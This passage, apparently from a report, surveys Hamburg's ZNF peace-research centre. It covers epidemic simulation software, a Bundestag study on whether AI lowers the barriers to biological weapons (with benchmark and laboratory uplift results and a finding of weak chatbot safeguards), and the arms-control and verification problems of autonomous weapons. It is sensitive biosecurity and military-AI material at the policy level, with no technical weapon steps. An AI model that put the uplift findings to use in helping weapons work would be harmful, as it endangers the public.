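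The team instead wrote three programs that simulate the spread of a disease. The simplest divides a population into groups and calculates how people move from one to another. In the textbook version, a population of N people consists of the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, each early case causes three more, and the number of infected people starts to fall once less than a third of the population is still susceptible. The BIGAUGE version adds a group for people who have been exposed to the disease, separates mild from severe cases and counts deaths. Users set the values with sliders. The program draws the expected course as a band to show uncertainty,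 and gives the day when patients would exceed normal hospital capacity.

The values stay fixed during a run, so to see what happens if infections slow after three weeks, a user has to start a new run from the day 21 results. The other two programs follow individual simulated people through places such as schools, workplaces and buses, which makes them better at estimating the effect of masks or school closures. One shares a user interface with the first program, under the name INDEEP. The other, ViruSim, builds on the free program CovaSim and lets users vary the properties of the virus, its variants and the vaccines.

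Hamburg's health authority tried out the first program during the COVID-19 pandemic. For about three months it requested projections from the team and compared them with the RKI's, which did not differ significantly. BIGAUGE staff had to run the calculations because the software was not yet ready for others to use. Jeremias finished his report on 30 November 2023, just before he planned to send the programs to authorities on USB sticks. The trial is good evidence that the model could match the RKI's projections, but it does not show that officials can use the software on their own, which was the main reason for building it.

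The pandemic also changed the project's social research by letting the team observe authorities in a real crisis. Natural outbreaks had been a side issue in the original plan. Helge Schumacher had already surveyed German authorities and found that most had procedures for analysing risks and responding to a crisis, though these differed greatly between agencies and levels of government. He also studied the commitment of BWC members to provide emergency help to a state under biological attack. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 had revived interest in this commitment, but the members still did not agree on how a state should request or provide help. The ZNF's ELBE project continues the domestic work by connecting state and local authorities for biological emergencies.

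### The study for the Bundestag

The centre's most direct work on artificial intelligence was a study for the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises members of parliament on new technology. At the initiative of the Defence Committee, TAB began to investigate whether AI and biotechnology together make biological weapons more likely, and it commissioned two expert studies. A Fraunhofer institute wrote one, on regulation. Dunja Sabra of the ZNF and Johannes Frieß of BOKU University in Vienna wrote the other, on the knowledge and technology that a biological weapon requires. Sabra managed that project.

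The ZNF says in *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence* that it presented its results in March 2025 after five months of research. BOKU's *Biotechnology and AI* dates the project from February to December 2025. The ZNF's account fits better with EPTA's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, an entry in a European database of technology assessments, which puts the start of TAB's own project in September 2024. BOKU's dates may include the time spent completing the written study.

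BOKU lists the questions in full:

- What did past users of biological weapons achieve, and why did others fail?
- How much depends on experience that scientific papers and published protocols do not convey?
- How important is practical testing?
- What scientific, technical, personnel and organisational resources does each kind of actor need?
- How far could gene editing, AI models and automated laboratories lower the threshold for laypeople, for people with a biology degree and for trained microbiologists?

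The last question distinguishes three groups that public debate often treats as one. A tool that is of little use to a layperson may still greatly help a microbiologist.

König and Sauter cite several of the study's findings. Sabra and Frieß traced state and terrorist programmes in detail, including al-Qaeda's, which according to intelligence assessments never made a working weapon. They judged that many states could probably produce biological weapons. They were less definite about AI, because terrorists differ so much in money and training that AI might help them in many different ways. They also found weak safeguards on some chatbots. In its own summary, the ZNF says that nobody can rule out a threat from new weapons developed with the help of AI, and calls for a coordinated international response.

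### Is practical skill still a barrier?

TAB published its conclusions as report 217 in the summer of 2026. König and Sauter, who wrote the report, take responsibility for selecting and interpreting the commissioned work, so the conclusions are TAB's and not the ZNF's. The report covers evidence up to May 2026.

They give much weight to tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot easily pass on in writing. When the Soviet programme moved production of one agent to a new site in the early 1980s, the staff there failed to produce it for two years despite having several hundred pages of instructions. They succeeded only after 65 scientists and engineers came from the original programme, and even then it took three more years. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, university-trained members and great persistence. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground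 in 1995, but its biological attacks had no effect.

These cases support the view that written instructions are not enough, but both predate AI systems that can answer questions about a failed experiment. König and Sauter use the sociologist Harry Collins's account of tacit knowledge, which distinguishes between kinds of know-how. Some is unwritten only because it is too laborious to record or because experts do not notice that they have it. Other skills are physical or depend on a team working together. A language model could plausibly supply much of the first kind, but its users would still have to practise physical movements themselves.

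Tests of knowledge suggest that models already do the former. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio published a test on troubleshooting virology experiments, with questions that are hard to answer by searching the internet. Experienced virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the experts. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models outscored about 80 per cent of experts on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

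In a 2026 study by the company Scale AI and several partners, 57 students, most of them in science or technical subjects, worked on biology tasks with or without language models. Those with the models performed about four times as well overall. The researchers had experts' scores for four of the tests, and the students with models outscored the experts on three of them.

In a laboratory study, the research organisations Active Site and METR randomly assigned 153 students with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted basic tasks of the kind that virologists and molecular biologists need, with no statistically significant difference in how many people completed them. This surprised many biosecurity experts and virologists, who had expected the models' high test scores to carry over to the laboratory.

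The trial is the best evidence that practical skill was still a barrier, because it measured what people did rather than what questions they could answer. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the participants were beginners. People who already have laboratory training may lack only the kind of advice that models now give well. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence* adds that the models in the trial dated from mid-2025. Companies had released considerably stronger ones by the time König and Sauter finished their work.

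Automation could also replace some of the manual skill. Commercial "cloud labs" carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. Customers still have to plan every step and interpret the results, but AI may make both easier. Fully autonomous laboratories exist for some tasks, such as improving enzymes. Adapting one to a dangerous agent would take a lot of money and expertise, so König and Sauter think this is mainly an option for states.

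They also doubted that AI could design an entirely new pathogen, because the necessary data on how genes determine a virus's behaviour do not exist. That judgement may need regular review. In August 2026 the medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, in an article that TAB lists on its project page, reported the first complete bacteriophages generated with AI. Bacteriophages infect bacteria, not people, so this result is still far from the design of a human pathogen.

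TAB left open whether AI substantially lowers the barriers to biological weapons, but its *AI and biotechnology* (2026) called this particularly unlikely for people without specialist and laboratory experience. That is a reasonable reading of the laboratory trial, though it gives no reassurance about trained biologists. Biological attacks made up only 0.02 per cent of recorded terrorist attacks, and the 33 between 1970 and 2019 killed nine people. This record is only partly reassuring, because the few attacks that caused illness or death used simple means, and König and Sauter expect help from AI to matter most in such attacks. States do not need AI for a biological weapons programme, but it could speed up parts of one.

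### From the report to policy

The Bundestag's research committee approved the report on 8 July 2026 and held a public hearing on it that day. According to TAB's *Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence*, the discussion was about whether AI makes biological weapons easier to develop or use, and how to reduce the risks without holding back useful research too much. The speakers included Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who helped create the virology test, and Roman Wölfel, head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, who spoke on biological weapons "between theory and practice". Una Jakob of PRIF covered international security. Nobody from the ZNF was on the programme, so the centre's influence on the hearing came through the study.

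The report offers parliament options in four areas. Germany could support the planned European Biotech Act, which would oblige companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. These checks would happen when a digital design becomes physical material, and they would work whether or not AI had helped with the design. Access controls for powerful biological models are harder to justify, since they might slow down vaccine and treatment research. TAB suggests that a standing panel of experts weigh the security benefits of these controls against the harm to research, and tighten or relax the rules as evidence changes. Germany could also improve outbreak detection and develop countermeasures faster, which would help against natural epidemics too.

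The fourth option concerns the BWC and is closest to the ZNF's own work. Since states have not agreed to short-notice inspections, König and Sauter propose structured declarations and voluntary visits in which experts from other countries review a state's facilities. Such visits would go further than public declarations because the experts could ask questions on the spot. But they would depend on the state's consent, and a government that was breaking the treaty could decide what to show.

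### Synthetic biology and converging technologies

Sabra and Frieß's study drew mainly on the past to assess present risks. A further project with BOKU aims to develop a method for assessing technologies before anyone has misused them. It covers synthetic biology, the design or redesign of organisms and their parts, and other technologies that could make such work easier or more dangerous. In *Synthetic biological weapons*, the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung (DSF) lists its funding for the project as 150,000 euros over 30 months. Jeremias, who leads the project, gave its length as 18 months in 2023, so the DSF may have extended it.

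The researchers plan to first describe each technology's potential for misuse, including how simple and accessible it is. They will then write four scenarios in which synthetic biology combines with another technology, and check whether each is plausible. Experts will discuss the scenarios in workshops and consider what oversight is missing at every level, from the individual scientist to the BWC. The group also wants to propose changes to Germany's national research strategy for the bioeconomy, which promotes the same technologies for civilian use.

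Scenarios can cover combinations for which there are no cases to count. But experts may overestimate how plausible a vivid scenario is, or overlook a dull one. BIGAUGE had already shown how hard it is to fit different biological risks into one scheme. The new project is less ambitious in that respect, since it only needs to compare possible misuses of related technologies and find gaps in the rules.

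## Autonomous weapons, military AI and the German research network

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some missile defence systems already work this way. Military AI also includes software that sorts intelligence, organises supplies or recommends targets to a commander. The ZNF's project lists include no research project on autonomous weapons or military AI. The work on autonomous weapons that people associate with Hamburg comes mostly from the IFSH.

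### The ZNF's own record

The ZNF lists five current projects, all of them in INFABRI, its group on biological risks. Only AiRisk appears from its title to involve artificial intelligence. The former projects dealt with biological and nuclear weapons, conflicts over land and water, and gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through a wild population. The only completed project on AI was the study for the Bundestag, which concerned biological weapons.

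The ZNF's 2019 annual report covers a year when the centre still had a physics professor and a full teaching programme. It lists 13 courses on subjects such as the atomic bomb projects of the Second World War, radiation protection, climate conflicts and North Korea's weapons of mass destruction. The public lecture series was about epidemics. All six theses were in physics: two on the krypton trap, three on detecting plutonium, and one on argon-37, a gas that can indicate an underground nuclear test.

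None of these titles mentions autonomous weapons or military AI. A few of the courses were broad enough to include a session on either subject, such as a seminar on current questions in the field and a lecture course that Gerald Kirchner taught with Götz Neuneck, a physicist from the IFSH. The theses in Kirchner's last report, for 2021 and 2022, were also on other subjects. Such lists could easily omit a single lecture, but a research programme would probably have left a record of theses, papers or grants.

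The centre also lacked the staff for research on autonomous weapons. In July 2019 the German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments on science policy, recommended expanding scientific and technical peace research at two or more existing sites. It said each site should normally have two permanent leadership posts, and it particularly wanted physicists and computer scientists. Hamburg was an obvious candidate because only it and Darmstadt had university professorships in the field. The university's president decided to refill Kirchner's chair, but the university later stopped the search. A second post in computer science might have given the ZNF the expertise it needed.

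### The danger of an arms race

The closest thing to a ZNF position on autonomous weapons is *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (Reuter, Altmann and colleagues, 2020), an article that Mirko Himmel, who worked on biological and chemical weapons at the centre, wrote with researchers from Darmstadt, Dortmund and Aachen. It gives an overview of scientific and technical peace and conflict research, with autonomous weapons as one topic among many. The passage on these weapons relies on earlier work by Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, and the political scientist Frank Sauer, so most of the credit belongs outside Hamburg.

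More than 30 countries had armed drones by then, but people still controlled the attacks remotely. The paper predicted a fast and intense arms race once any state deployed autonomous weapons in significant numbers, unless states agreed on a binding ban within a few years. It also warned of accidental war. If two hostile fleets of autonomous weapons faced each other at close range during a crisis, one fleet's program could misclassify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire, and the other's would return fire at once. The two sides would have seconds to react, compared with some minutes of warning in a nuclear missile attack, so the people with the authority to decide on war might find out only after it had started.

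No such war has happened, so the argument depends on the incentives it describes. A commander who insists that a person approve each shot will react more slowly than an opponent who does not. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the human check, even if both would be safer keeping it. An agreement to keep it could help both.

Human approval may also mean little in practice. Reuter and colleagues expect armed forces to use AI to take in more information and to plan and react faster, until people struggle to follow the fighting, let alone direct it. An officer who approves a computer's recommendations at that speed has formal control but little chance to notice a mistake. *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, similarly advises governments to consider the risks that these weapons share with other uses of AI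 in decisions to use force.

### Limits before deployment

The DSF's aim for the Hamburg chair is preventive arms control, in which states limit a weapon before their armed forces introduce it. At that stage, they have no arsenals to destroy and no military plans built around the weapon. Waiting can be dangerous. Reuter and colleagues recall that missiles with several warheads raised the prospect of a first strike that could disarm the other side. Cold War treaties contained some of the most urgent dangers but did not stop the general race for better weapons.

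The ban on blinding laser weapons, the usual precedent for banning autonomous weapons, is a weak one. In 1995, states added it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Governments considered blinding lasers cruel and saw no military need for them, but an autonomous drone can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link and can react faster than any operator.

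Early limits also require governments to judge a technology while they know little about it. They may ban something harmless or hold back civilian research. If they wait for better evidence, armies and manufacturers will have more to lose from a ban.

It is already too late to prevent some autonomous weapons. GIGA (2026), another Hamburg research institute, reports their use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and argues that they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. It also concludes that traditional arms control is obsolete because these weapons are developed from dual-use civilian AI. That conclusion goes too far, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has a working inspection system even though many of the substances it covers have civilian uses. However, there is no test for autonomy comparable to identifying a chemical from a sample.

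Rosert and Sauer (2020) argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that autonomous weapons, unlike other weapons, cannot be banned as a category, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, not a recognisable object like a landmine. States could instead regulate how armed forces use autonomy, and Rosert and Sauer support requiring meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target.

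Such a rule needs a definition of control. Dahlmann and Dickow, then at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, argued that if Germany was serious about outlawing these weapons internationally, it should first define the term itself, for example in a defence ministry strategy document. Without a definition, a government could say that an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is in control.

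### Why software is hard to verify

Even a clear rule would be difficult to verify. A remotely controlled drone might carry a camera, a radio link, a computer and a missile. The computer marks possible targets on a screen, and an operator decides whether to fire. To make the drone autonomous, its owner may only need to change the program so that it fires once the confidence score for a target is high enough. The drone looks the same afterwards. Inspectors can count such drones and estimate their range, but they cannot see whether firing requires an operator's decision.

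Hardware gives some clues about whether a weapon is remotely controlled. A weapon without a radio receiver, for example, cannot be controlled remotely after launch. But a receiver does not prove remote control, because an autonomous weapon may have one too.

Inspectors could ask to examine the program, but a state has good reason to refuse, since an enemy who knew the code could learn how to deceive the weapon. Programs that learn from data are also hard to assess because their behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical values that even their developers cannot read as a set of rules.

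If a state agreed anyway and the inspectors approved a program, they could record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program file. Any change to the file would change the code. The NuDiVe exercise of 2022 used such fingerprints to protect its data. A match on a later visit would show that the approved program was on the drone that day, but not what the drone had run the day before or what the army might load an hour after the inspectors left. Inspectors could not seal the software for years, as they can a container of plutonium, because armed forces have to update it regularly.

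Reuter and colleagues describe a related problem with 3-D printers and machines that synthesise DNA. The control data alone determine which of many products these machines make, which makes it easier for weapons technology to spread and harder to check whether states are respecting a ban.

Some supporters of limits on autonomous weapons have proposed checking attacks afterwards. For every attack, the weapon and its control station would store the sensor images and the operator's commands. The state would keep this record secret but immediately deposit a digital fingerprint of it with an international body. If another country later disputed the attack, inspectors could examine the record and confirm that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was deposited.

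This would make it harder to invent an operator's decision after a scandal. But a record that was false from the start would pass the test, just as a fake warhead could pass every later comparison with a template made from it. Timestamps might show that an operator had only two seconds to decide, but not whether the operator understood the situation. The method also applies only to weapons that a state has used, so it would not detect a stockpile of autonomous weapons or a program held back for a major war.

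### Machine learning as a tool for inspectors

AI may be more useful for verifying other agreements. Reuter and colleagues want new data science methods and better measuring techniques to help the International Atomic Energy Agency find undeclared plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. They also see room for better data analysis in the nuclear test-ban monitoring network. For biological and chemical weapons, they recommend using more public information and having independent scientists assess it critically.

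A machine learning program could, for example, rank sites by how closely their satellite images and trade records resemble those of known plants. But secret plants are very rare. Suppose five of the 10,000 industrial sites it screens are secret plants. If the program flags 90 per cent of the plants and 1 per cent of the other sites, it will flag four or five plants and about 100 other sites. Analysts would have far fewer sites to study, but about 96 per cent of the flagged sites would be false alarms.

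The program would therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but its results would be a poor basis for an accusation. Its error rates would also be uncertain, because there are few known secret plants to learn from and governments can disguise new ones. Inspectors would still need physical evidence, such as the radiation and gas measurements that the ZNF studied.

### The IFSH and its studies

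The IFSH has its own management and staff, and much of its research is in political science, but people easily confuse it with the ZNF. Both have the university's name in their titles, both had offices at Beim Schlump 83, and they ran a joint colloquium on peace and security. From autumn 2019, INFABRI also met regularly with IFSH researchers to discuss arms control and new technologies. Some people belong to both the university and the IFSH. Elvira Rosert, for example, was a junior professor at the university and a researcher at the IFSH when she wrote with Sauer.

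The IFSH's largest contribution in this area has added to the confusion because it was announced in 2019 as a University of Hamburg project. IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* describes a research and advisory project that the Foreign Office has funded in two phases since 2019. The project has four modules, covering social science, natural science, joint work and passing results to policymakers. None of its 13 listed participants appears on the ZNF's staff list. The IFSH had already published on the subject in 2016, in Alwardt and Krüger's *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*.

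"Mind over Metal", one of the project's studies, examined public opinion on autonomous weapons and appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in February 2026. Ondřej Rosendorf and Anja Dahlmann of the IFSH conducted it with Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka. Almost all earlier experiments had used American respondents, and many had described an attack on terrorists, which might have made people more willing to approve of the weapons.

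In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues describe a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They varied what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

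Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, but information about the risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four. The type of enemy made no significant difference, which makes it less likely that terrorist scenarios inflated support in earlier studies, though a small effect is still possible. The reaction to risk suggests that many people judge these weapons partly by how well they work. Opposition might then decline if governments could persuade people that the weapons rarely make mistakes. But people may react differently to a real attack than to an imagined one.

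The other study, Dahlmann's "Contesting control", appeared in *Contemporary Security Policy* on 20 September 2026. Dahlmann heads the IFSH's Berlin office. The study examines "norm stagnation" in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, or how a proposed international rule can remain under discussion for years without becoming law. The talks began in 2014, and the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

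A group of government experts finished its work in early September with an agreed text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made. The talks stalled again at the CCW's review conference in November, where Russia first blocked the agenda and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

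Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will continue talking until 2028. Supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one elsewhere, where no single state has a veto. SIPRI had already noted in 2025 that processes outside the CCW were gaining ground. Such a treaty might set a standard, but it would not bind a military power that refused to join.

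### The wider German network

The ZNF and the IFSH belong to a small research community. In the 1980s scientists formed the first working groups in Bochum, Darmstadt, Hamburg and Kiel, and in 1996 they founded FONAS, the association that later campaigned for the Hamburg chair. In 2020 Reuter and colleagues counted only one university post besides the professorships in Darmstadt and Hamburg, a junior professorship in Aachen. They explained that the field is too small for universities to build it up on their own initiative, and that work spanning several faculties rarely fits any one faculty's plans when a professorship becomes vacant.

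The community meets at the Science Peace Security conferences. About 100 researchers attended the conference in Darmstadt from 25 to 27 September 2019, and Himmel was one of the four editors of its proceedings. According to the ZNF's annual report, the centre's contributions covered biological and chemical arms control, hazardous chemicals and the debate on dual-use research. The centre's nuclear specialists were in Jülich that week for the first NuDiVe exercise.

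Other groups work directly on autonomous weapons. Universität Paderborn leads MEHUCO, a four-year network on meaningful human control with about 2.25 million euros in funding from the federal research ministry. Its members include researchers from the University of Hamburg, but that alone does not make it a ZNF project.

The Foreign Office also funds CNTR, a cluster for scientific and technical research on arms control formed by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Giessen. CNTR's 2025 Monitor covered military AI. The ZNF is not a partner in CNTR, but it works with PRIF and Giessen in CBWnet.
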